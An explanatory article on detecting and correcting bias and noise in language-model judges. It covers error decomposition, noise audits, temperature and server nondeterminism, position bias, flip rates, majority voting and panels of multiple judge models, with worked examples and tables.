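# Systematic bias and noise in large language model assessments: how to detect and correct them before a decision

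## What bias and noise are, and how a language model produces a score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give first assessments of student essays, research papers, grant applications and the output of other AI systems. A teacher, editor, funder or engineer then decides what to do. An assessment here means any mark, ranking or verdict on an item, and an AI judge is a language model that gives one. People test an AI judge by comparing its assessments with a reference judgement, usually the verdict of one or more human experts.

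An assessment's error is the difference between it and the reference judgement, and it can come from bias or noise. Bias is the average signed error. A judge that marks essays one point too high on average has a bias of +1. Noise is unwanted scatter between assessments that ought to agree. A judge that gives the same essay 5 on one occasion and 7 on the next is noisy, even if the essay deserves a 6. Averaging several assessments reduces noise but not bias, which can be corrected by subtracting a constant from every score. This subtraction leaves the noise unchanged.

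### How the two add up

Statisticians often summarise error by squaring each error and taking the average, which gives the mean squared error. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. The result splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, or the standard deviation squared. If we write each error as b + d, where b is the average error and d is the deviation from it, the squared error is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average to zero, so the middle term drops out when we average over all the errors, and the mean squared error equals b² plus the variance.

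An AI judge whose errors average +1 point with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging four independent runs divides the variance by four, which lowers the mean squared error to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Subtracting one point from every score removes the bias, which lowers it to 0 + 1 = 1 with a single run. Doing both lowers it to 0.25. For this judge, correcting the bias alone reduces error more than averaging four runs does, and averaging more runs could at best match it.

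The word "independent" carries a lot of weight in that calculation, and whether it holds depends on where the noise comes from.

### Three kinds of noise

The usual vocabulary comes from research on people. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) collects cases in which doctors, courts and inspectors gave different answers to the same problem, or one professional gave different answers at different times of day. Its best-known example is an insurance company, which Kahneman described in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The company constructed realistic, routine cases of insuring financial firms against fraud, and about fifty underwriters, who set premiums, each put a dollar value on them. The measure of noise was the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average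 of those two premiums.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median gap of 55% between underwriters. Two underwriters quoting 8,000 and 14,000 dollars for the same policy would be about that far apart. The gap was 43% among the company's claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out. In the book's survey of 828 executives from various industries, the median expected variation between experts was 10%.

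Kahneman and his co-authors call such an exercise a noise audit, and they divide what it finds into three kinds:

- **Level noise** is a difference between judges in average leniency. One marker gives everybody more than another does.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference in which particular items a judge rates high or low, beyond average leniency. Two equally lenient markers may still part ways over a terse essay.
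- **Occasion noise** is the difference between repeated assessments of one item by the same judge.

All three kinds of noise occur among AI judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had three models score the same outputs. For faithfulness to the source text, Mistral Large 3 gave a mean score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823, a level noise of 0.075 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Across ten repeated runs of one judge, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. Between the three judges it was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. The standard deviation between judges combines level and pattern noise, but most of the disagreement was between models, so no number of reruns would have removed it.

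In the worked example, suppose only 0.2 of the noise variance of 1 is occasion noise and the other 0.8 is pattern noise, the judge's stable reaction to particular items. Averaging four runs then cuts the 0.2 to 0.05 but leaves the 0.8 unchanged, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.05 = 1.85 instead of 1.25. Averaging over different models can reduce pattern noise, but only to the extent that the models don't share mistakes. The section on five models scoring the same answers covers this limit.

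Whether a marker's leniency counts as bias or level noise also depends on how the essays are assigned. If a university assigns them at random to twenty markers, one marker's leniency is level noise, because it benefits only the students who happen to get that marker. If a single AI model replaces the markers, that noise disappears, but any leniency or severity in the model affects all students alike and counts as bias.

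### Why noise is easier to measure than bias

The insurance audit could measure noise without knowing the right premium. Each assessment is the sum of the right answer, the bias and some random scatter. Subtracting one assessment from another by the same judge of the same case cancels the right answer and the bias, leaving only the difference in scatter. For independent runs, the average squared difference is twice the noise variance. If two runs give a paper 6 and 8, the squared difference is 4, so the pair's estimate of the variance is 2. A usable estimate needs many such pairs.

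The same subtraction explains why repeating an assessment cannot reveal bias. A judge that gives a paper worth 5 a score of 8 a hundred times looks perfectly reliable. Detecting the three-point error normally requires a reference judgement from another source.

However, an assessor can sometimes detect bias without knowing the right score, if they know that a particular feature should make no difference. In a counterfactual test, the assessor changes only that feature and checks whether the score changes. For example, swapping the order of two answers can show that an AI judge prefers whichever comes first, even if no expert has said which answer is better. Such a test can detect only the bias it was designed to find, and it cannot detect general leniency.

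### From a document to a score

An AI judge produces a score the same way it produces any other text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe that process step by step in *The Token Not Taken*.

First, a program joins the instructions, the rubric (the criteria and what each mark means), the document and the request for a mark into one text. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each a number. The model passes the tokens through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position, weighted by how well the positions match. The result at the final position is a list of numbers that can reflect the whole text, including the rubric and the document.

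From that list the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here z is the raw score and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. A decoder then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one.

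Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with four candidate tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If these tokens were the marks 7, 6, 8 and 5, their probabilities would affect marking as shown in the table below. The last column, calculated from those probabilities, is the occasion noise that sampling would produce.

| Temperature | Mark 7 | Mark 6 | Mark 8 | Mark 5 | Standard deviation of the mark |
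|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.86 |

At temperature 1, more than a third of runs return something other than 7. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most probable mark. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software always chooses the most probable token. This removes the random draw but not the bias, so if the essay deserves a 5, the model now gives it a 7 on every run.

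Taking the top token also discards information. The probability-weighted mean at temperature 1 is 6.90, which reflects the slight downward lean of the alternatives. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings with human preferences on two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate than the most likely mark in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because whole marks often tie. Some commercial services do not reveal the probabilities, or reveal only the top few, so the mean cannot always be calculated.

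Many AI judges write an explanation before the mark. The explanation becomes part of the text from which the model computes the mark, and it often nearly settles the result. For GPT-4o scoring single answers, Wang and colleagues measured an average spread of 0.103 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. Written reasoning moves the uncertainty from the mark into the explanation, because another run may follow a different line of argument. Only repeated runs can detect this uncertainty, so the smaller figure does not mean lower noise. The same applies to reasoning models, which write long and often hidden reasoning before they answer.

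### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

Even without the random draw, the same request to the same model often produces different text. Horace He identified the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to produce its raw scores, so adding them in a different order can shift those scores slightly.

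He argued that identical requests can get different results because they are processed in batches of different sizes. A server handles requests from many users together, and the size of the group determines how its software splits up the additions. A request sent at a busy hour therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic from the same request at a quiet one, and the user cannot see this. The popular explanation was that graphics chips work on many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. He argued that this is mostly wrong, since the operations in a model's normal run give identical results when repeated on identical input.

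Horace He sent one prompt, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman, a thousand times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Replacing the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size made all thousand texts identical, but it also made the model slower. In a separate timing test, the better of two deterministic versions took 42 seconds, while the standard software took 26.

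Such tiny shifts matter only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 next-token decisions, once alone and once in a batch of 32. The leading token changed in 62 of them, all among the 4.3% of decisions where the two best raw scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the model alone a second time changed nothing. But small rates accumulate over a long text. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of complete answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before the model was retrained to reduce the effect. An AI judge that writes a page of reasoning before its mark also encounters many near-ties.

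Their model showed no disturbance at a text length of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, in a batch of eight, more than half the decisions shifted slightly. A repeatability test on documents of one length, run at one time of day, can therefore give perfectly stable results and still be a poor guide to ordinary use.

Identical requests can also get different answers when a server reuses saved work. Servers save the processed form of text that begins many requests, which could include a rubric placed before every essay. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this reuse by sending requests one at a time, so that no other user's traffic could interfere, and answers still differed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of AI judges' verdicts changed at temperature zero, depending on the model, but did not isolate the causes. The section on one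 judge asked the same question fifty times covers repeated runs in detail.

### Scores, comparisons and verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) separates two tasks that people often treat as interchangeable. An AI judge can score a single item, say from 1 to 10, or it can compare two items and name the better one or declare a tie. A third common task is to give one item a pass/fail verdict.

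Single scores and comparisons are open to different errors. Leniency and differences in how judges use the scale distort single scores. A comparison cancels leniency, since it would raise both items equally, but introduces position bias, where the judge favours an answer because of its place in the order. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and average the two results. Comparisons can also overstate a judge's certainty, because it may pick a winner between two answers to which it would give the same score.

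Noise makes position bias look smaller than it is. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first, minus its accuracy when that answer comes second. If these accuracies are 80% and 60% without noise, the bias is 20 points. If one verdict in ten then flips at random, the observed accuracies become 74% and 58%, and the apparent bias falls to 16 points. A flip probability of q multiplies the apparent bias by 1 − 2q, so a noisy judge can appear unbiased until repeated runs show how often its verdicts flip.

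A pass/fail verdict gives the least information of the three outputs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains that the model assigns probabilities to the tokens for "yes" and "no", and the verdict records only which is larger. Answers with a 51% and a 99% probability of "yes" both pass, although the first could easily fail on the next run.

Two numbers describe the accuracy of pass/fail verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad items that it fails. Suppose experts consider 80 of 100 answers good and 20 bad. The AI judge passes 72 of the good ones, a sensitivity of 72/80 = 0.90, and fails 14 of the bad ones, a specificity of 14/20 = 0.70. It agrees with the experts on 86 answers. A judge that passed everything would agree on 80 despite a specificity of zero, so agreement alone makes a judge look better than it is when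 most items are good. The overall pass rate can also mislead. This judge passes 78% of the answers, close to the true 80%, because the 8 good answers it fails nearly offset the 6 bad ones it passes. These errors would not cancel in a batch with a much larger share of bad answers. The section on correcting a pass rate explains how to adjust for this.

For scores, researchers often report rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores put items in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Take five essays:

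| Essay | Expert's mark | AI judge's mark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| D | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| E | 9 | 8 | −1 |

The expert's order from worst to best is A, B, C, D, E, and the AI judge's is B, A, C, E, D. Four essays are one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. Spearman's formula, the most common one for rank correlation, gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. That would be a respectable result in most studies, but it doesn't reflect that the AI judge's marks average 1.2 points too high. Adding ten points to every AI mark would leave the correlation at 0.8.

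The errors also show score compression. The AI judge's marks range from 5 to 9, while the expert's range from 3 to 9, and the judge overrates the weakest essay most and underrates the best one. Subtracting the average error of 1.2 from every mark would still leave essay A 1.8 points too high. The correlation may matter most when ranking applicants for a prize, but the signed errors near the pass mark matter far more when deciding who fails a course.

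### When the experts disagree

All these measures treat the reference judgement as correct. Often it is one expert's opinion, and another expert would have given a different one. The error identity can partly account for this. If experts' scores vary around a common mean with a variance of 1, comparing an AI judge with a single expert adds 1 to its mean squared error, so even a judge that always gave the mean score would have an error of 1.

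Averaging the experts removes most of this extra error, but it can make an AI judge look better than a human when it isn't. Suppose an AI judge has no bias and is exactly as noisy as a human expert, each with a noise variance of 1. The AI judge's average squared distance from the mean of a large panel is 1, while the average squared distance between two individual experts is 2. A report that puts those figures side by side makes the AI judge look twice as good as a human, when the only difference is that it was compared with a panel mean, which is less noisy than one expert's score.

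He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this effect in three studies of AI judges for software. They use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a pooled rating as the one correct answer. In one study, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. When they marked how well each message described the change, on a scale from 0 to 4, all six gave the same mark for only 8.5% of the messages, and their marks spread over two points or more for nearly half. To compare humans and AI judges fairly, He and colleagues scored each human rater against the pooled rating of the others, just as they scored the AI judge against the panel. The best AI judge in each study fell short of a human overall. Replacing these judges with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 brought no consistent gain.

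Some AI judges had seemed to beat the humans on the most disputed items, partly because of how researchers select those items. Choosing cases where these particular people disagreed guarantees that they will agree poorly there, but it doesn't put an outsider at the same disadvantage. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the outsider's place, that human showed the same apparent advantage on disputed summaries of code.

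The disagreement described so far could still be scatter around one right answer. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, presents a case that is harder to explain this way, using 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The scores of one AI judge, computed as probability-weighted means, correlated 0.55 on average with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because each crowdworker's ratings predicted those of the rest of the group fairly well, with correlations above 0.6. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the AI judge's scores did. Model size does not explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. This judge was the largest of six from one family, and the smallest, at one sixty-fourth of its size, correlated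 0.13 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with which system had written the summary, so they seem to have been consistently measuring something different from what the experts measured. The procedure may be as responsible for this as the people, because the experts saw each other's ratings before a second round and the crowdworkers did not. The data do not establish that either group was right.

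Averaging more ratings cannot resolve this kind of difference. Bias is relative to a standard, so someone must first choose whose judgement counts. The same AI judge may be a point too generous by one panel's standard and a point too harsh by another's. A bias estimate is still useful to an institution that has chosen a standard and can name the panel that represents it. A figure for "agreement with humans" has no clear meaning unless readers know which humans were consulted.

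On some tasks, even one careful rater would accept more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where several ratings are correct because an item is ambiguous or people disagree on principle. For example, whether a reply is "toxic" can depend on context that the instructions leave open to interpretation. If raters must choose one answer, their ratings hide this ambiguity, and an AI judge that chooses another defensible answer is marked wrong. Asking raters for every answer they would accept avoids the problem but takes more work per item. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes a related argument that studies should explain disagreement among specialists and not just treat it as a fault in the data. On such tasks, it is sensible to test whether an AI judge's rating falls within the range that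 competent people defend, and a single signed error is a poor measure of this.

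## One judge asked the same question fifty times

A single run of an AI judge doesn't show whether the next run would agree. In a study published in June 2026, Yagubyan put each question to the same judge fifty times. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The 29 tasks ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and role play, and each came with two answers, one written by GPT-4o-mini and one by the larger GPT-4o.

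Each judge compared the two answers fifty times, in random order each time, and could pick a winner or declare a tie. It also scored each answer separately fifty times on a scale from 1 to 10. The main runs used a temperature of 1.

### Most tasks were steady and a few were close to chance

Yagubyan's main measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that did not return the most common verdict. If 43 of 50 runs prefer one answer, 5 prefer the other and 2 are ties, the flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. The mean flip rate over both judges was 13.6%. The medians were much lower, 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, because a minority of tasks produced most of the flips. For each judge, 8 of the 29 tasks (28%) had a flip rate above 20%. The per-task results show no flips on 11 tasks for one judge and 14 for the other, although the study's summary gives lower counts.

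Yagubyan takes the mean flip rate to imply that about one comparison in seven would change on a rerun. This is too low, because the flip rate is the chance that one run departs from the majority verdict, and when two runs are compared, either can depart. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 24% for f = 14%. Applying the formula to each task's flip rate and averaging the results gives about 18% for both judges. A third possible verdict can only raise this figure.

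The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task. Picking at random among the judge's three possible verdicts would give a higher rate, about 67%, though Yagubyan calls the result worse than a fair 50/50 split. The most common verdict on this task was a tie, in 44% of runs, which may well be a reasonable response to two good answers.

Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality as a stress test, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to a pile of essays of mixed quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the effect of closeness. They asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the order swapped. The model kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest ones. *Decision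 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when the same question was repeated unchanged. It tested Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Over five passes, verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

### Comparisons and separate scores

When scored separately, the two answers received almost the same scores. Their mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the overall difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons lead a judge to name winners even when it scores the answers almost equally for quality.

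The test does not quite support this, because it compares the two sets as groups, so a task where the first answer is better cancels one where the second is better. Fifty scores per answer are enough to examine each pair separately. A single score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two fifty-run means has a standard error of 0.60 × √(2/50) = 0.12. Noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 points. The observed gaps were two to four times as large, so some of the differences were probably real, if small. Scores above 9 leave little room at the top of the scale, and a comparison may detect differences that whole marks out of 10 are too coarse to show. It is still sensible to report scores alongside comparisons, since a win does not show how large the difference is.

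Yagubyan also split the variance of the scores and attributed 55.3% to differences between questions and 44.7% to differences between runs on the same question. These shares depend on the items as much as on the judge. The variance between runs was 0.36, which was a large share of the total because the answers differed so little, with a variance of about 0.44. Among essays whose quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would make up 0.36/(4 + 0.36), or 8% of the variance. The standard deviation between runs, 0.60, is the better figure to apply to other settings, though it may be too low for mid-range work because scores near the maximum have less room to vary.

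### Rewording the prompt and lowering the temperature

On ten of the tasks, Yagubyan tried a second prompt meant to be equivalent to the first, with twenty runs of each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks for each of two judges), and flip rates changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points. However, the prompts differed in more than wording, since the first asked for only a label and the second told the judge to think step by step before giving one. On close pairs, two batches of twenty runs with the same prompt could also produce different majorities, and Yagubyan does not report how often they would.

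*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) includes that baseline for the AI judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. Rerunning the judge unchanged altered the outcome for 21.2% of the benchmark's prompts. Asking the judge for only the label raised that share by a further 28.2 percentage points and lowered the total score by 4.09 points. Criteria that put accuracy first raised the rerun share by 6.7 percentage points, and presenting the task as coding assistance raised it by 3.8. Changing the form of the answer therefore had a large effect beyond noise, compared with a modest effect from changes of emphasis. This is a good reason to count a model with a different prompt as a different judge, as Wei and colleagues do.

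Setting the temperature to zero reduced the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the small differences in server arithmetic described in the previous section, but position bias could also explain some of them. One task still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero, and a judge with no randomness would produce the same rate if it always chose the same position and the order kept changing.

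### How position bias can pass for noise

Suppose a judge always picks the first answer shown. If the order is fixed, it gives the same verdict all fifty times and looks perfectly reliable. If the order is random, each answer comes first about half the time, so the flip rate is about 50% and the judge seems to choose at random. Yagubyan's main runs used a random order, so the 13.6% mixes occasion noise and position bias in unknown proportions.

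The study reports a position bias for GPT-4o-mini because "answer A" won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks. This finding is doubtful. Yagubyan defines A once as the answer shown first and elsewhere as the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, and these can't be the same if the order is random. The second definition fits the data better. If A meant the first position, a judge that always preferred the same answer would alternate between A and B as the order changed, so its flip rate would be near 50%. The many flip rates of zero could then occur only if the judge chose by position alone. Under the second definition, GPT-4o-mini's answers could have won the 21 tasks because they were better or because of self-preference, which Yagubyan acknowledges as a possible cause.

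*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges at temperature zero and repeated most of the comparisons three to five times with the answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with itself more than any other judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. It also had the strongest position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of those pairs, and on 37% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Anyone who had only repeated the runs, without swapping the answers, would have chosen this judge as the most dependable.

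To separate the two errors, an assessor needs several runs in each order. Call the two answers X and Y. Let p₁ be the share of runs that X wins when it comes first, and p₂ the share it wins when it comes second. Their average, (p₁ + p₂)/2, is the judge's preference for X with the effect of order removed. Half their difference, (p₁ − p₂)/2, is the pull of the first position, and it is negative if the judge favours the second. Four imaginary judges, none of which declares ties, show how the numbers differ:

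| Judge | X wins when first | X wins when second | Flip rate in a fixed order | Flip rate in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers X and leans towards the first position | 90% | 50% | 10% or 50% | 30% |
| Always prefers X | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), and in a random order it splits exactly into noise and position:

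variance in random order = average of p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) + ((p₁ − p₂)/2)²

For the judge that prefers X and leans towards the first position, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Occasion noise accounts for 0.17 of this, and the order of the answers accounts for 0.04. For the judge that always picks the first answer, the whole variance of 0.25 comes from the order.

A single pair gives only a rough estimate. With ten runs in each order, the pull of 0.2 in the third row has a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging over a hundred such pairs brings the standard error below 0.01, so it is usually better to use extra runs on new pairs than on repeating the same ones.

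*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a smaller version with three requests per pair, two identical and one with the answers swapped. To estimate position bias, it takes the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped and subtracts the share that change when the request is repeated. Random flips shrink this difference just as they shrink the accuracy gap in the previous section, so the method can understate position bias but not overstate it. One decision model tested, Tev1, gave the same verdict whenever a request was repeated but changed 24% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

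### Correcting for position

A bias measured on one task may not apply to another. Brocai and Becker examined cases where swapping the order of two texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict. The model had favoured the first text in 97% of these cases when judging the readability of school texts, but in only 3% when judging student essays. Subtracting a constant estimated on the school texts would have made the bias on the essays worse.

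Running both orders and averaging the results avoids this problem, because each answer appears equally often in each position. However, many assessors record a tie when the two orders give different winners, which can lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts.

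Position bias can have little effect on a ranking of many items. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict after a swap on just 22% of the school texts and otherwise nearly always chose the first text. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. Pairs that are far apart in quality largely determine a ranking, and even a judge with a strong position bias gets more of those right. A decision between two close finalists doesn't have these easier comparisons to offset the bias.

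Position can also bias separate scores, because a rubric lists the possible marks in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared the average of ten readings with the marks in a fixed order to the average of ten with the order balanced. Since both averages contain ten readings, the difference between them comes from removing bias, not from reducing noise. Balancing raised the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 conditions and detectably lowered it in none. A random order did about as well.

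### Whether the models of 2026 are steadier

Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts to judges from 2024 and 2026. The table covers 439 pairs of answers, mostly to ordinary user requests. The last column is the share of verdicts that changed after a swap minus the share that changed on repetition.

| Judge | Year | Temperature | Same verdict on repetition | Effect of position (points, approximate) |
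|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 group | 0 | 95.9% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 group | 0 | 95.4% | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | default | 98.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | 0 | 97.0% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | default | 96.4% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 0 | 91.1% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | default | 90.7% | 6 |

Position bias fell sharply in the newer judges, but their consistency when asked the same question again changed much less. Three of the five repeated more of their verdicts than GPT-4o did, including two that ran without the advantage of temperature zero, and the other two repeated fewer.

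Norman and colleagues also found mixed results. They measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.96 on MT-Bench and 0.90 on the harder JudgeBench. Two models held steady on the harder questions: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.98 on both benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.96 and 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, scored only 0.89 and 0.87. Separate scores can be even steadier. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a second request changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's, even though its format was also slightly different.

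None of these measurements used Yagubyan's close pairs, so they cannot show how far the 13.6% would fall with a current model. Some judges also still show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to choose the better of two summaries. The share of verdicts that reversed when the order was swapped ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These are open models from 2025, and some of the reversals will be occasion noise. Written reasoning may explain part of the difference between studies. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering were almost immune to position in multiple-choice and multi-document tasks, and Norman and colleagues had switched such reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

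How much the remaining noise matters depends on the decision. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time, and no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Arena-Hard rerun that changed 21.2% of outcomes moved the total by only about a point. An engineer comparing two systems over thousands of items can often ignore noise of this size, but it matters more when the decision concerns one item. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. The same version or versions scored best in all three rounds for only 16 tables.

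### What a majority vote recovers

The usual remedy for occasion noise is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose the runs are independent and each matches the judge's long-run majority verdict 86% of the time. With three runs, the probability that all three match it is 0.86³ = 0.636, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.311, so the vote matches the long-run majority verdict about 95% of the time.

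Yagubyan found that real votes did worse than this. A single run matched the fifty-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and it took eleven to reach 95%. The simple calculation treats every task as equally unstable, but most had little noise and a few had a great deal. On a task with a flip rate of 46%, three runs raise the chance of recovering the majority from 54% to 56%, and eleven runs raise it to 61%. The fifty-run majority on such a task is only 27 to 23, so another fifty runs could easily reverse it.

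The majority verdict can also be wrong. Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as "incorrect outcomes", but the study has no reference judgement to establish that. If a judge gets the same 80 pairs in a hundred right on every run and the other 20 wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%. If its errors were independent from run to run, a majority vote over three runs would raise its accuracy to about 90%.

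Real judges can be close to the first case. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had several models vote repeatedly on LLMBar. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A correlation of 1 would mean that every vote fails on the same items. Votes from different models might share fewer errors, which the next section examines.

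Yagubyan recommends five to ten runs at first, then twenty to fifty on the comparisons that remain borderline. The first step is useful because it identifies the unstable items in few runs, provided that half the runs present the pair in each order. The second is harder to justify for an individual decision. After a split of 27 to 23, the assessor already knows that the judge has no clear preference, and recording a tie or passing the pair to a person is more useful than another fifty runs.

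## Five models scoring the same answers

Repeating one judge cannot remove its consistent biases, so the obvious next step is to ask other models. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by having five models answer the same questions and then judge all the answers, including their own. Four were large models from different developers, and the fifth, Qwen 2.5 7B, was much smaller. Each model wrote ten answers to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions. For MindEval, a test of mental health support, each model held each of 50 simulated therapy sessions with an artificial patient five times.

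The table shows average MT-Bench scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Each row is a model's answers and each column is a judge.

| Answers by | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
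| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
| Judge's average | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

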